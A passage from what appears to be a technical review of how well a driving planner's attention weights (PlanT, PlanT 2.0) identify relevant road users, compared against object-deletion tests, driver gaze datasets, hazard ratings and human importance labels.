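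The gap between PlanT and PlanCNN is hard to interpret because they differ in both the planner and the explanation method. Erasing a vehicle measures PlanCNN's response to it fairly directly, so the lower score may mean that PlanCNN responds to the wrong vehicles. PlanCNN does drive a little worse, with a driving score of 77.47 against 81.36 for PlanT. But erasing vehicles one at a time may also be a poor way to rank them. Ranking PlanT's vehicles by erasure as well would help to separate these possibilities. If that ranking also scored about 97 per cent, the vehicles PlanT attends to would probably be much the same as those that affect its driving. A much lower score would suggest that PlanT's attention shows which vehicles are dangerous better than it shows which ones PlanT responds to.

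The nearest-vehicle rule is also a weak baseline, because PlanT's input covers 30 metres in every direction and the closest vehicle may be alongside, behind or waiting in the next lane. A rule that picked the nearest vehicle ahead on the planned route would be almost as simple and a much stronger baseline. PlanT's attention is sometimes misplaced in a similar way. In one failure that Renz and colleagues show, a car close behind the ego vehicle gets the highest score, and the relevant vehicle is missed.

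### Removing objects from PlanT 2.0

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ran the missing kind of test on the successor model, deleting objects one at a time from each of more than 80,000 scenes. The scenes came from two simulated CARLA towns, where the traffic simulator SUMO moved the other road users. Each scene is a single frame, and neighbouring frames may be much alike, so the number of independent situations could be well below 80,000.

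They combine the effects on speed and path into one number for each object,

R = max(Δv / 2.0, ADE / 1.5)

where Δv is the change in planned speed in metres per second, and ADE is the average distance in metres between matching points on the old and new paths. An object is relevant if R is greater than 1. The divisors are the noise floors that come from reordering the objects. Suppose that deleting the crossing car raises the planned speed from 3 to 8 metres per second and shifts the path by 0.3 metres on average. Then R is the larger of 2.5 and 0.2, and the car is relevant because of its effect on speed.

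Attention scores have no natural cut-off of this kind, so the study uses a drop-off rule. The rule ranks the objects from highest to lowest attention score and divides each score by the next one down. It cuts the list between the first two objects whose ratio exceeds a threshold β, and marks every object above the cut as relevant. The following example uses invented scores.

| Object | Attention score | Ratio to the next score |
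|---|---|---|
| Departing car | 6.0 | 1.20 |
| Crossing car | 5.0 | 2.50 |
| Cyclist | 2.0 | 1.11 |
| Parked van | 1.8 | none |

With β = 1.1, the first ratio is large enough, so the rule marks only the departing car. With β = 2.0, the first ratio is too small but the second is large enough, so the rule marks both cars. With β = 3.0, neither ratio is large enough, and the rule marks nothing. A higher threshold usually makes the rule stricter, because more scenes end up with no marked object, but in a scene like this one, raising the threshold can also add an object.

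The study reports recall, the share of relevant objects that the attention rule marks, and precision, the share of marked objects that are relevant. The figures below use the score that sums attention weights over all heads and layers. A scene counts as a junction scene if the ego vehicle is approaching a junction and is within 50 metres of its centre.

| Measure | Straight road, single lane | Straight road, multi-lane | Junction, single lane | Junction, multi-lane |
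|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object (β = 1.1) | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects (β = 1.1) | no such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one marked object (β = 2.0) | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two marked objects (β = 2.0) | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

The recall and precision rows use different thresholds, each chosen because it gave the best overall result for that measure, so no single version of the method achieves both sets of figures. Lowering β improves recall but reduces precision. Of the other two scores, rollout was more precise than the sum but found fewer of the relevant objects. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute this to rollout's multiplication across layers, which favours objects with high weights in many layers over those with a strong weight in only a few.

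### What the recall figures mean

The 98.3 per cent on single-lane straight roads was achieved on an easy task. The object that matters there is nearly always the vehicle directly ahead, and attention tends to fall on that vehicle whether or not it matters. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT 2.0 may have learned this from its expert, which sets its speed according to the distance and relative speed of the object ahead. A rule that always marked the vehicle ahead might do equally well. The study includes no such rule and no distance baseline, so it cannot show how much attention adds on these roads.

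In scenes with two relevant objects, recall falls to about 48 per cent on every road type where such scenes occur. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez conclude that it is difficult to identify several relevant objects at once from attention. In their example, two slow cars block both lanes ahead, but the method marks only the one in the ego vehicle's lane.

The threshold could explain much of this drop. At β = 1.1, the rule marks only one object whenever the top score is more than 10 per cent above the second. When two objects are relevant, marking one gives a recall of at most 50 per cent. The three reported figures are just below that limit, as they would be if the rule marked only the top-ranked object and that object were relevant about 96 per cent of the time. The other relevant object may often have ranked second, like the crossing car in the invented example, or it may have ranked much lower. Counting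 how often both relevant objects rank in the top two would settle this without new runs of the planner.

### What the precision figures mean

Precision is 25 to 52 per cent. On straight roads, most of the false alarms probably come from scenes in which no single object changes the plan by more than the noise floors, rather than from attention picking the wrong object. Ordinary driving has many such scenes, and any object the rule marks in them counts as a false alarm. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez exclude these scenes when calculating recall but not precision, and they do not report how many there are.

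If the top-ranked object on single-lane straight roads is the right one in 98 per cent of scenes that contain a relevant object, a precision of 27.9 per cent would mean that about seven in ten of the scenes with one marked object contained no relevant object. This estimate is rough because it combines published figures from two thresholds, but it suggests that on these roads the method seldom ranks the wrong object first when a relevant one is present, and that its main fault is marking an object when none is relevant. When it marks two objects on such a road, precision cannot exceed 50 per cent, because these scenes never contain more than one relevant object.

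Part of this fault comes from the drop-off rule, which uses only the ratios between objects' scores. It doesn't distinguish a scene where objects receive half of the attention from one where they receive a twentieth and the route and map tokens receive the rest. A rule that also required a minimum score might leave more of the empty scenes unmarked.

Empty scenes also explain how the driving test and the removal test can both be right. Renz and colleagues' expert drives no worse when it sees a harmless car on an open road, but the removal test counts selecting that car as an error. Attention can therefore score almost 97 per cent on the driving test and have a precision of 28 per cent on the removal test. The two studies also used different models and read the attention weights from different output tokens.

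Lusvarghi and Gozalvez make one more comparison, using only scenes in which all three attention scores found every relevant object. They divided the score of each relevant object by the average score of the irrelevant ones. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times larger for the removal measure than for attention. The difference would matter to anyone who reads the sizes of the weights, for instance from how brightly an object is highlighted. The comparison is somewhat unfair to attention, because deleting an irrelevant object can have almost no effect, while the softmax gives every object at least some weight.

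### How good is the removal standard?

All these figures assume that deleting one object at a time shows what PlanT 2.0 responds to. The first difficulty is that the noise floors can hide real responses. A path shift counts only if it averages more than 1.5 metres, so a shift that grew steadily along the 20 metres of planned path would have to reach almost three metres at the far end, nearly the width of a lane. If the planner moved over by one metre to leave room for a cyclist, the cyclist would count as irrelevant and any attention on the cyclist as a false alarm. Lower floors could raise precision noticeably. Their effect on recall is harder to predict, because there would be more relevant objects to find and the added ones would affect the plan less.

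Some noise also exceeds the floors. They are 99th percentiles, so reordering the objects changes the planned speed by more than 2.0 metres per second about once in 100 times. Deleting an object can change the order too, if every later object moves up one place in the list. If each deletion independently carried the same 1 per cent risk, a scene with 20 objects would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one object looking relevant only because of the order. The real risk is probably smaller on straight single-lane roads, since that rate would have produced some scenes with two relevant objects, and there were none. It could be higher at junctions, where a planner close to switching between waiting and going may do so after a trivial change.

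Researchers could reduce this noise without changing the planner by running each scene in many random orders, with and without the object, and comparing the averages. If the variations between orders are independent, averaging over 25 orders would cut the noise to a fifth and allow much lower floors.

Redundant objects create a different problem, the one that Serrano and Smith met in documents that repeat themselves. Suppose the ego vehicle is behind two cars in a queue and the planner chooses these speeds:

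| Objects present | Planned speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Both cars | 3.0 |
| Nearer car deleted | 4.5 |
| Farther car deleted | 3.0 |
| Both cars deleted | 9.0 |

Deleting either car alone changes the speed by no more than 2.0 metres per second, so both cars would be classed as irrelevant in the study. Together they account for a drop of 6 metres per second. Attention on the nearer car would count as a false alarm, although most engineers would say that the planner was responding to it. Queues are common on single-lane roads, where precision was only 28 per cent, so such cases could change that figure considerably.

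Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did not delete objects in pairs, although doing so would take only about two seconds per scene. Twenty objects make 190 pairs, and Renz and colleagues measured roughly 11 milliseconds per run for the original PlanT. Serrano and Smith's method would take even less time. It involves deleting objects in order of attention until the plan changes by more than the noise floor, and then checking whether another ranking could change the plan that much with fewer deletions.

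Deletion can also produce scenes that the planner has rarely or never met in training. This is a much smaller worry than with the black patches in Kim and Canny's images, because a list with one car fewer usually still describes an ordinary street. But if the first car in a stationary queue disappears, the second is standing in the road for no visible reason, and the planner may treat it as a broken-down vehicle and steer around it. That manoeuvre would make the deleted car seem relevant. One check would be to move objects or change their speed instead of deleting them. If an object seemed relevant under deletion but not under these milder changes, the deletion result would be suspect.

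The study covers one planner, trained to imitate one rule-based expert, and three ways of combining its attention weights. A planner trained to imitate a different expert might not focus on the vehicle ahead. The same planner might also distribute its attention differently after retraining, as some of Wiegreffe and Pinter's text models did. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained PlanT 2.0 from three random starting points, so repeating the analysis on several trained copies would take only modest work. A score that also used the value vectors might find more of the relevant objects. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the three scores tested than against other ways of using attention weights.

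The recall at junctions with a single relevant object is stronger evidence that attention misses objects the planner responds to, because neither empty scenes nor the 50 per cent ceiling affects it. The relevant object also had a large measured effect, changing the speed by more than 7 kilometres per hour or substantially changing the path. Yet attention missed it in about 15 per cent of these scenes, even at the threshold that gave the best recall. Of the possible objections, noise from the order of the objects is the most likely to reduce this number, because it could make an irrelevant object seem relevant, and low attention to it would be correct. Repeating the junction deletions with the objects in several orders would show how many of the misses are real.

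## What does a driver's gaze show about which objects matter?

Deleting objects from a planner's input shows which ones it responds to, but not which ones it should respond to. Drivers' eye movements could provide a human standard, because people look towards what they need to see in detail, and an eye tracker can record this without asking them anything. But the tracker records only a series of gaze positions. Researchers need several steps to turn these into a list of objects, and their choices at each step can change the list.

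### From eye movements to a gaze map

Eyes rest on one spot for a moment (a fixation) and then jump to the next (a saccade). The brain largely suppresses vision during saccades and blinks, so fixations are the useful part of a gaze recording.

Palazzi, Abati and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention*, explain how they processed the recordings for DR(eye)VE, a dataset made in a moving car. The driver wore glasses that tracked the pupils 60 times a second and filmed the view ahead, while a camera on the roof filmed the road from a steadier position. For each frame, software matched visual features in the two images to compute a homography, a geometric transformation that carries a gaze point from one view to the other. It then collected the gaze points from 25 frames, about one second, and projected them all into the middle frame. The gaze map at pixel (x, y) of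 frame t is

Fₜ(x, y) = maxᵢ N((x, y) | qᵢ, Σ)

where qᵢ is a projected gaze point and i runs over the frames in the window. N is a Gaussian, a rounded blob that is highest at qᵢ and fades with distance, and Σ sets its width. Finally, the software scales the map to add up to 1.

The formula takes a maximum rather than a sum, so a quick glance leaves a peak as high as a long stare. In one example, two brief glances at traffic lights stay visible in the map. But the map shows little about how long the driver looked at anything.

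When several people watch the same video in a laboratory, researchers can pool their fixations on each frame and need less pooling over time.

The last step matches the map to objects. In *DriverGaze360*, Govil, Stricker and Rambach keep only the parts of the map above a threshold. They label a road user, sign or traffic light as attended if its outline overlaps those parts at all.

### Settings that change the answer

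A one-second window works well when the ego vehicle is following another car at a constant distance. At a junction it causes errors, because road users move during that second. If a driver fixated a crossing car half a second before the current frame, and that car is travelling at 10 metres per second, it has since moved five metres. The homography roughly corrects for the camera's motion but not for the car's, so the blob lands on whatever is now where the car was. Fang, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *DADA-2000*, note that such a window preserves the course of attention but makes it harder to locate the object involved in a crash, and they supply maps both with and without it. A very short window contains at most one fixation from a single driver, so it omits everything else that the driver is keeping track of.

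The width of the blur matters just as much. Palazzi and colleagues set the variance at 200, a standard deviation of about 14 pixels, to match the measured error of the glasses. If a driver fixates a car and a pedestrian stands 40 pixels away, the map's value at the pedestrian is exp(−40² / 2σ²) times its peak, where σ is the standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of the blur | Map value at the pedestrian | Attended at a threshold of 0.5? |
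|---|---|---|
| 14 pixels | 0.02 | no |
| 40 pixels | 0.61 | yes |

Real data show a similar effect. In *Learning Where to Attend Like a Human Driver*, Palazzi, Solera and colleagues (2016) checked what lay under the gaze map as they raised the threshold, which shrinks the map towards the fixated points. The shares of vehicles, people and traffic lights rose, while those of pavements, buildings, trees and sky fell. They infer that drivers were looking at the first group and that the second mostly happened to be nearby. At a low threshold, then, a gaze map also covers much of what surrounds the objects the driver looked at.

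Overlapping objects are as hard to separate in a gaze map as in an attention map. The blob around a fixation can be wider than a distant cyclist and so also touch the lorry behind. This can happen even with the exact object outlines that Govil and colleagues take from a simulator.

Other researchers instead label each image with the one object that the driver is looking at. *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) describes a dataset labelled this way, UD-FSG, which has 373,488 pairs of face and road images from 35 drivers in real traffic. *TransGaze-Object* (2026) uses these labels to train a model that predicts the object. Because each image has only one label, a driver who is looking at the cyclist cannot also be recorded as watching the crossing car. According to *From Scene to Object* (2026), most datasets provide only gaze maps of the whole scene, so their users have to match gaze to objects themselves.

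### Four datasets with four different tasks

*Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-A. The table compares it with the three datasets already mentioned for studying gaze maps.

| Dataset | Recordings | People | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR(eye)VE | 74 drives of 5 minutes, 555,000 frames | 8 drivers, one per drive | drive a car on real roads |
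| BDD-A | 1,232 clips of 10 seconds, 3.5 hours | 45 viewers, at least 4 per clip | watch as a driving instructor would, and press a key to correct or warn the learner |
| DADA-2000 | 2,000 accident clips, 6.1 hours | 20 viewers, at least 5 per clip | watch as if driving, then watch again to find the object in the crash |
| DriverGaze360 | about 9 hours, 1 million frames | 19 drivers, one at a time | drive in the CARLA simulator with a view in every direction |

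DR(eye)VE is the closest to ordinary driving, which is mostly uneventful. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2023), in *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze*, labelled the manoeuvres and found that the car was going straight in 93 per cent of frames. Xia and colleagues counted an average of one car and 0.04 pedestrians per frame in DR(eye)VE, compared with 4.4 cars and 0.25 pedestrians in BDD-A. They built BDD-A from clips that start 6.5 seconds before a driver brakes and end 3.5 seconds after.

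The accident clips in DADA-2000 come from video websites. Fang and colleagues observed that viewers' fixations converged when the crash object appeared, which suggests that people agree on what matters in an emergency. Some of this agreement may have come from the procedure. Each viewer watched 40 clips in a row, all of the same accident type where possible, so someone who had just seen several pedestrians hit would know what to look for. In their 2021 review, Kotseruba and Tsotsos warn that this kind of priming may inflate performance in hazard studies. Viewers also remembered the crash when they watched a clip for the second time.

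The same recordings also show when people notice an object, which a label on a single frame can't show. *DADA* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2019) compares the moment when viewers first noticed the crash object with the start of the accident window, which begins when half of the object has come into view.

DriverGaze360 is the only one of the four that covers the areas beside and behind the car. Its drivers directed 6 per cent of their gaze to the rear view, in line with the 5 to 10 per cent that Govil and colleagues cite for real roads. But one overall percentage is a coarse check on a simulator. The review by Kotseruba and Tsotsos cites a survey of validation studies in which gaze in simulators failed to match gaze on the road, however sophisticated the simulator. It also describes one newer experiment at junctions that found a good match when the driving was at least moderately demanding.

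### Seeing without looking

The fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision, covers only about two degrees of the visual field. Drivers also use peripheral vision, which covers more than 95 per cent of the field. Experienced drivers can keep a car in its lane with peripheral vision alone, according to an experiment that Kotseruba and Tsotsos review, but drivers who rely on it alone react slowly when the car ahead brakes. Peripheral vision also helps people detect hazards and recognise some road signs. It is poor at separating objects that are close together, so a driver may notice a group of people at the kerb but be unable to tell them apart.

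In DR(eye)VE, drivers mostly look towards the vanishing point, where the road meets the horizon. They often do not look at road signs, oncoming cars or pedestrians on the pavement. Palazzi and colleagues explain this by peripheral vision and by the shape of roads, since most objects first appear near the vanishing point and drivers have already seen them by the time they come close. The explanation is reasonable, but the recordings do not test it, because a driver who noticed a cyclist in peripheral vision could produce the same gaze map as one who missed the cyclist.

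People can also shift their attention without moving their eyes, which psychologists call covert attention. A driver approaching the junction may look at the crossing car while keeping track of the cyclist, but an eye tracker records only one location at a time.

### Looking without seeing

The opposite failure, looking at something without noticing it, is at least as well known. Kotseruba and Tsotsos review experiments on change blindness, in which people fail to notice an obvious change to a scene after a brief interruption. Drivers in such experiments missed changes to traffic signs even when told to look for changes. On real roads, investigators call accidents of this kind "looked but failed to see" accidents. Typically, a driver at a T-junction looks along the main road and then pulls out in front of an approaching motorcycle. Motorcycles are small and blend into the background, and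 drivers who also ride motorcycles make this mistake less often.

In such a case the gaze map would mark the motorcycle as attended, although the driver's behaviour shows that it didn't affect the decision. The same kind of error occurs when a planner's attention weight falls on an object that doesn't change the planner's output.

Many fixations have nothing to do with driving. Palazzi and colleagues picked out the stretches of DR(eye)VE where the gaze map correlated weakly (below 0.3) with the average map for that drive, a total of 108,060 frames, or about 20 per cent of the dataset. Annotators sorted them into measurement errors, inattentive looks (at an advertisement, for example), looks that depended on the individual driver (such as reading a sign on an unfamiliar road), and a remainder labelled "acting", in which the driver was turning, overtaking or doing something similar. The 20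 per cent therefore includes more than inattentive looks, and it would also miss any that happened to fall near the middle of the road.

Drivers sometimes need to look where there is no object, as when they check an empty side road before pulling out. *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2024), a later study of four datasets, estimates that only 22 to 27 per cent of the scenes with turning, lane changes or giving way involved another vehicle in conflict with the ego vehicle; in the rest, the roads were empty.

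### Watching a road and driving on it

The gaze data in BDD-A and DADA-2000 come from people who watched videos without controlling a vehicle. The review by Kotseruba and Tsotsos describes an experiment in which people who controlled the vehicle scanned the surroundings less, looked closer to the car, and reacted to hazards 1 to 1.5 seconds later than people who only watched. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 14 to 21 metres in that time. Passive viewers may therefore look at hazards that a driver would not have time to look at. Other experiments suggest a simple remedy called shadow driving, in which viewers turn a wheel and press pedals to match the video. One study found that it produced the same distribution of attention as active control.

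The MAAD dataset allows a more direct comparison because it contains the fixations of people who watched the DR(eye)VE videos in a laboratory. Kotseruba and Tsotsos compared these with the drivers' fixations on the same stretches of road. The two sets were similar where the driver had right of way. Where the driver had to give way, the driver's fixations peaked at both edges of the image, because the driver looked into side mirrors and through side windows, while the laboratory viewers looked closer to the centre. At one three-way junction, the driver repeatedly checked the joining road, but the viewers watched the middle of the picture or passing vehicles. The viewers had little choice, because the camera did not show what the driver could see by turning their head.

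This affects objects like the crossing car in our junction scene. A driver who has to give way looks to the side early to check for it, but a laboratory viewer may not see it until it enters the picture.

Viewers may also not know where the driver plans to go. To test how much the plan matters, Kotseruba and Tsotsos trained a model to predict gaze in DR(eye)VE from video, with and without information about the next manoeuvre, the distance to the junction and who had priority. They scored its predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two maps and is zero when they are identical. For giving way at junctions without traffic lights, the extra information reduced the mismatch from 3.11 to 2.09. Where people look evidently depends on where they are about to go. An object-level planner such as PlanT receives its route as an input, so gaze from someone who didn't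 know the route, or who was about to turn off it, is a poor standard for judging that planner.

### Errors in the recordings

Gaze data also contain recording and processing errors. Kotseruba and Tsotsos checked the raw DR(eye)VE recordings and found that the videos from the glasses and the roof camera were out of sync, in most cases by about seven frames. That is roughly a quarter of a second, in which a car crossing at 10 metres per second moves 2.5 metres. In a tenth of the videos the gap was more than a second. The original gaze maps also included glances at the speedometer and at passengers. When drivers turned their heads to look outside the roof camera's view, the software sometimes placed the fixation at an arbitrary point in the scene.

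In their 2024 study, Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that blinks and saccades made up 27 per cent of the DR(eye)VE data and 18 per cent of MAAD. They also found that the homography's median error was within 20 pixels for most videos, but more than 13 per cent of frames contained outliers, half of them over 200 pixels. The errors were larger at night, in rain and towards the edges of the image, where drivers check for crossing traffic.

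Kotseruba and Tsotsos corrected the data by realigning the videos, keeping only fixations, fixing outliers by hand and replacing the homography between frames with optical flow, which tracks the motion of individual pixels. They moved fixations outside the camera's view to the nearest edge of the image to preserve their direction. With the corrected data, the mismatch for one prediction model fell from 1.81 to 1.21 and the correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.66. A fourth common score, which rewards high values exactly at fixated points, became worse for every model tested. Even so, a good part of what had looked like unpredictable human behaviour was probably measurement error.

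### The case for gaze

Many researchers who know these problems still use gaze, and they have good arguments for it. Xia and colleagues argue that pooling the gaze of several viewers deals with two of the problems. Idle glances differ from person to person, so averaging removes them. People also look at competing objects in different orders, so four viewers of the same frame will often look at several important objects between them, which a single driver cannot do.

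To test this, they showed laboratory viewers 200 ten-second clips from DR(eye)VE. The viewers' pooled gaze maps covered a larger share of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists than the original driver's map did. They then asked 32 people online which map better matched where a good driver would look. The participants chose the laboratory map in 71 per cent of 736 trials.

The result supports pooling, but less strongly than it seems to. Four people will look at more objects than one, whether they are driving or watching video, so a fairer test would compare one viewer with one driver. The experiment also used the driver's maps from before the corrections, so the judges may have rejected some because of misaligned video or misplaced fixations. Most importantly, the judges were watching video too, so they would not have noticed if a map left out a look into the side road that the camera did not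 show. Xia and colleagues claim only that their maps show where a good driver should look from a third person's perspective.

Pooling can also remove useful fixations. If one viewer in four spots a pedestrian, averaging gives that pedestrian a low value, and a threshold may then delete it. Fang and colleagues object to averaging for this reason and keep each viewer's fixations. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, shows a BDD-A scene in which an oncoming vehicle that deserves attention receives none. In a DADA-2000 scene, the gaze is on the vehicle that caused the first collision, while approaching motorcycles and pedestrians that could be involved in a second collision are unmarked.

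There is better evidence that drivers look mainly at things relevant to driving. In the experiments that Kotseruba and Tsotsos review, drivers checked the speedometer more often when told to prioritise keeping a set speed, and they missed changes to trees and buildings more often than changes to vehicles and signs. Gaze also doesn't depend on introspection, because drivers move their eyes before anyone asks them what matters. People who rate or label hazards have to decide what counts as important and may rationalise their choices. Gaze is therefore a useful check on other human judgements, though it is too indirect to replace them.

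### Proposed repairs

One group of proposals adds information about objects. As Govil and colleagues describe it, SAGE, a method that Pal, Mondal and Christensen published in 2020, treats all road users as a single foreground class and adds them to the gaze map that a model learns to predict. The map then includes pedestrians whom the driver saw only peripherally. But it also includes every parked car, so it partly shows where road users are and can no longer help to decide which of them matter.

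Govil and colleagues keep only the objects that the gaze map touches. Training a model to outline all objects as well as predict gaze reduced the mismatch with human gaze from 1.127 to 1.092, and outlining only the objects touched by the gaze map reduced it to 1.067. These are small gains in predicting where people look, and they don't show that the objects people looked at were the important ones. This selection also again leaves out any object that the driver noticed without looking at it.

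MAAD, by Gopinath and colleagues (2021), addresses awareness more directly by trying to estimate "attended awareness", meaning the parts of a scene that a person has looked at recently and is probably still aware of. The dataset contains gaze from 23 people who watched the DR(eye)VE videos and altered copies, some of them blurred or rotated. Such an estimate could include a cyclist the driver looked at three seconds ago, which a one-second window would miss. It is less useful when a driver looks at a motorcycle but fails to see it, because the eye movements may be the same as those of a driver who did see it. Checking these estimates requires evidence other than gaze, such as viewers' answers when the video is stopped and they are asked what is there.

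Kotseruba and Tsotsos think new recordings would help more than new models. They ask for videos several minutes long with a 180-degree view, calibrated cameras, labels for distraction and glances inside the car, and the raw data. They also want laboratory viewers to get the same instructions as the drivers.

### What a fixation licenses

A fixation on the crossing car is fairly good evidence that the driver wanted information about it, but it doesn't show that the car affected the driving. A driver may look at the cyclist, see that the cyclist is staying on the pavement and carry on as before. The look was sensible, but the driver would have driven the same way without the cyclist there. Of the four meanings of "relevant", gaze is closest to what could become dangerous. Without a braking or steering response to support it, gaze is weak evidence of what made the driver stop.

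Fixations straight ahead are the least informative, because people look there anyway. Palazzi and colleagues found that one fixed map, the average of all training maps, correlated at 0.48 with drivers' gaze on new recordings, while their trained network reached only 0.55. On the unusual frames, where drivers looked away from the centre, the correlation fell to 0.17 for the fixed map and 0.30 for the network. Drivers therefore look at the car in front partly because of where it is, much as PlanT 2.0's attention tends to fall on the vehicle ahead whether or not it matters. If a planner's attention and human gaze both fall on that car, the agreement could come from two separate biases rather than from the car's importance.

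A fixation away from the centre is better evidence of an object's importance, but it isn't reliable either. Xia and colleagues assume that frames with unusual gaze are the critical ones and train their model on them more often. When Kotseruba and Tsotsos tried similar weighting, they found that unusual gaze did not always coincide with a driver's actions, and that the weighting may have amplified noise.

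A missing fixation is much weaker evidence, especially from one person. Suppose each viewer has a 30 per cent chance of fixating a relevant cyclist and otherwise relies on peripheral vision. A single driver then fails to fixate the cyclist 70 per cent of the time. If viewers look independently, four of them all miss the cyclist in 24 per cent of cases, and 20 of them in less than 0.1 per cent. The true figures for groups would be higher, because people watching the same video tend to look at the same places and cannot see into the same side roads.

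Researchers comparing a planner's attention with gaze can therefore reasonably measure recall, the share of fixated objects that also receive attention. Precision is much less trustworthy, because it counts every object that nobody looked at as irrelevant. If a planner gives weight to the cyclist and no viewer looked there, the gaze map alone is not enough to conclude that the planner was wrong.

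## What do hazard ratings and importance labels show that gaze does not?

A gaze map cannot distinguish a cyclist whom the driver judged harmless from one whom the driver never noticed. Asking people helps, because an annotator who studies a frame and leaves the cyclist unmarked has probably judged the cyclist unimportant. People can also report what they saw only in peripheral vision, and leave out an advertisement they happened to look at. But their answers depend heavily on the question, and researchers have asked several different ones.

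### Six tasks

| Task | When people answer | What it yields for each object |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how risky the scene is | after a picture or clip | nothing, only a number for the scene |
| Hold down a key for the current level of risk | throughout a clip | nothing directly, only a curve over time |
| Press a key on noticing a hazard | at that moment | nothing directly, only a time |
| Click on the hazard | at that moment | a time, for the object clicked |
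| Mark every important object | at a chosen frame | yes or no |
| Grade or rank the objects | at a chosen frame | a level, or a place in an order |

Hazard perception research usually relies on key presses. Learner drivers in Britain take a test of this kind, in which they score more points for responding earlier to a developing hazard. *Risk perception* (Bazilinskyy, Eisma and colleagues, 2020) used dashcam videos to study people from different parts of the world. In such videos the presses come in bursts, for example as the car approaches pedestrians, with long gaps between them. Viewers who press just after the crossing car appears are probably responding to that car, but they need time to react, and the cyclist may have swerved in the meantime. A click shows which hazard the viewer means, although people tend to click on one hazard and leave the rest unmarked.

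Continuous ratings can distinguish a short spike in perceived risk from a long period of unease, which one rating per clip cannot do. In *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (2025), 20 licensed drivers watched 113 clips of real driving, and the video played only while they held down a key for one of five risk levels. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) instead combined 141,628 single ratings of clips from 2,164 people with measurements from a driving simulator to estimate how perceived risk rose and fell within each event. The timing of a spike narrows down which object caused it but does not identify the object.

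### What a scene rating measures

De Winter, Hoogmoed and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of how reliable scene ratings are, in *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision*. They took 210 photographs from KITTI, a set of recordings made from a car driving around Karlsruhe. Each online rater saw 100 of the photographs and answered "As a driver, how risky would you judge this situation" for each, on a scale from 0 to 10. After removing duplicates and careless responses, the researchers had 1,378 raters and about 650 ratings per photograph.

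The average ratings were very stable. Averages from one half of the raters correlated at 0.98 with those from the other half. Individual people's ratings matched the group average much less closely. The mean correlation was 0.41, and for about one person in 20 it was zero or negative.

De Winter and colleagues then tried to predict the average ratings with a formula that used only two features from an object detector: the number of people in the picture and the average size of the boxes around road users, a rough measure of how close they were. Its predictions correlated at 0.62 with the average ratings, a stronger correlation than about 85 per cent of individual raters achieved. Adding the car's speed raised the correlation to 0.75, although no rater had been told the speed. Slower driving went with higher ratings, probably because the driver had already slowed down for difficult places.

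The formula predicts the ratings fairly well, even though it doesn't distinguish a pedestrian about to step into the road from one walking away. A planner could therefore match human scene ratings closely while attending to the wrong objects, so a close match isn't enough to validate its attention.

The formula's worst underestimate was for a photograph of a railway crossing, which people rated at 50 out of 100 and the formula at 30. The other road users were far away, and the detector had no category for railway tracks. To see whether a model with more general knowledge would do better, Driessen, Dodou and colleagues (2024), in *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test*, gave the same photographs to GPT-4V, a 2023 model that answers questions about images. Given one photograph at a time, it answered "20" out of 100 in 74 per cent of cases, and the correlation with human ratings was only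 0.38. With four photographs per request and the answers to 24 differently worded questions pooled into one score, the correlation rose to 0.78. Adding the two detector features and the speed raised it to 0.83. These ratings still describe whole scenes, so even a perfect correlation would not show which objects the model had relied on.

### From a scene to an object

Researchers could turn scene ratings into object scores by removing one object at a time, as they already do with planners. One group of people would rate the junction as it is, and another would rate it without the crossing car. The difference between the two average ratings would be the perceived risk that the car adds. Repeating this for each object would give human scores in the same form as those from the deletion test on PlanT 2.0.

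The formula's coefficients cannot replace this experiment. Each additional person in a photograph was associated with about 2.6 more points of risk out of 100, but photographs with people also tend to show town centres, which differ from motorways in many other ways that could affect risk.

The experiment would need many raters. The average ratings of the 210 photographs had a standard deviation of 8 points. Given that spread and the correlation of 0.41, a single rating typically misses the photograph's average by about 18 points, even after allowing for people who rate everything high or low. Reliably detecting a drop of 5 points therefore takes roughly 200 raters for each version of the scene. A scene with ten objects has 11 versions, so it needs about 2,200 ratings. The 137,000 ratings that de Winter and colleagues collected would have covered about 60 such scenes. A simulator makes it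 easy to produce the versions, whereas editing photographs can leave traces that raters notice. Redundant hazards would also distort the scores, as they do in deletion tests on planners.

### Asking about objects directly

Marking objects takes less work, and most datasets of object importance are made this way. Gao, Tawari and Martin (2019), in *Goal-oriented Object Importance Estimation in On-road Driving Videos*, filmed 743 passages through junctions in two Californian towns. In one frame per second, annotators drew a box around every road user relevant to the driver's control decision. They imagined that they were driving and knew whether the car would turn or go straight on. They marked nothing in 56.6 per cent of the frames, one object in 38.3 per cent and more than one in 5.1 per cent. According to *Interaction Graphs for Object Importance Estimation in On-road Driving Videos* (2020),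 which uses the same data, the annotators were experienced drivers.

The frames with no marked objects are valuable because many of PlanT 2.0's false alarms probably came from scenes where no single object mattered. But Gao and colleagues removed the frames with a red light, where annotators marked nothing because nothing on the road affected the driver's decision. They did so because their dataset covers only road users. Without these frames, the dataset cannot show whether a planner waiting at a red light puts its attention on an irrelevant car.

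Gao and colleagues also measured how much the labels depend on where the car is going. They trained a model to predict the labels from video, with and without the planned path, and scored it by average precision, which combines precision and recall over all cut-offs. Adding the path raised the score from 42.7 to 51.7 per cent on left turns and from 48.8 to 58.3 on right turns, but only from 71.4 to 73.2 when the car went straight. The labels therefore depend on the route, as gaze does. *On-Road Object Importance Estimation* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later presented a larger dataset from the driver's view and a model that combines several such influences on importance.

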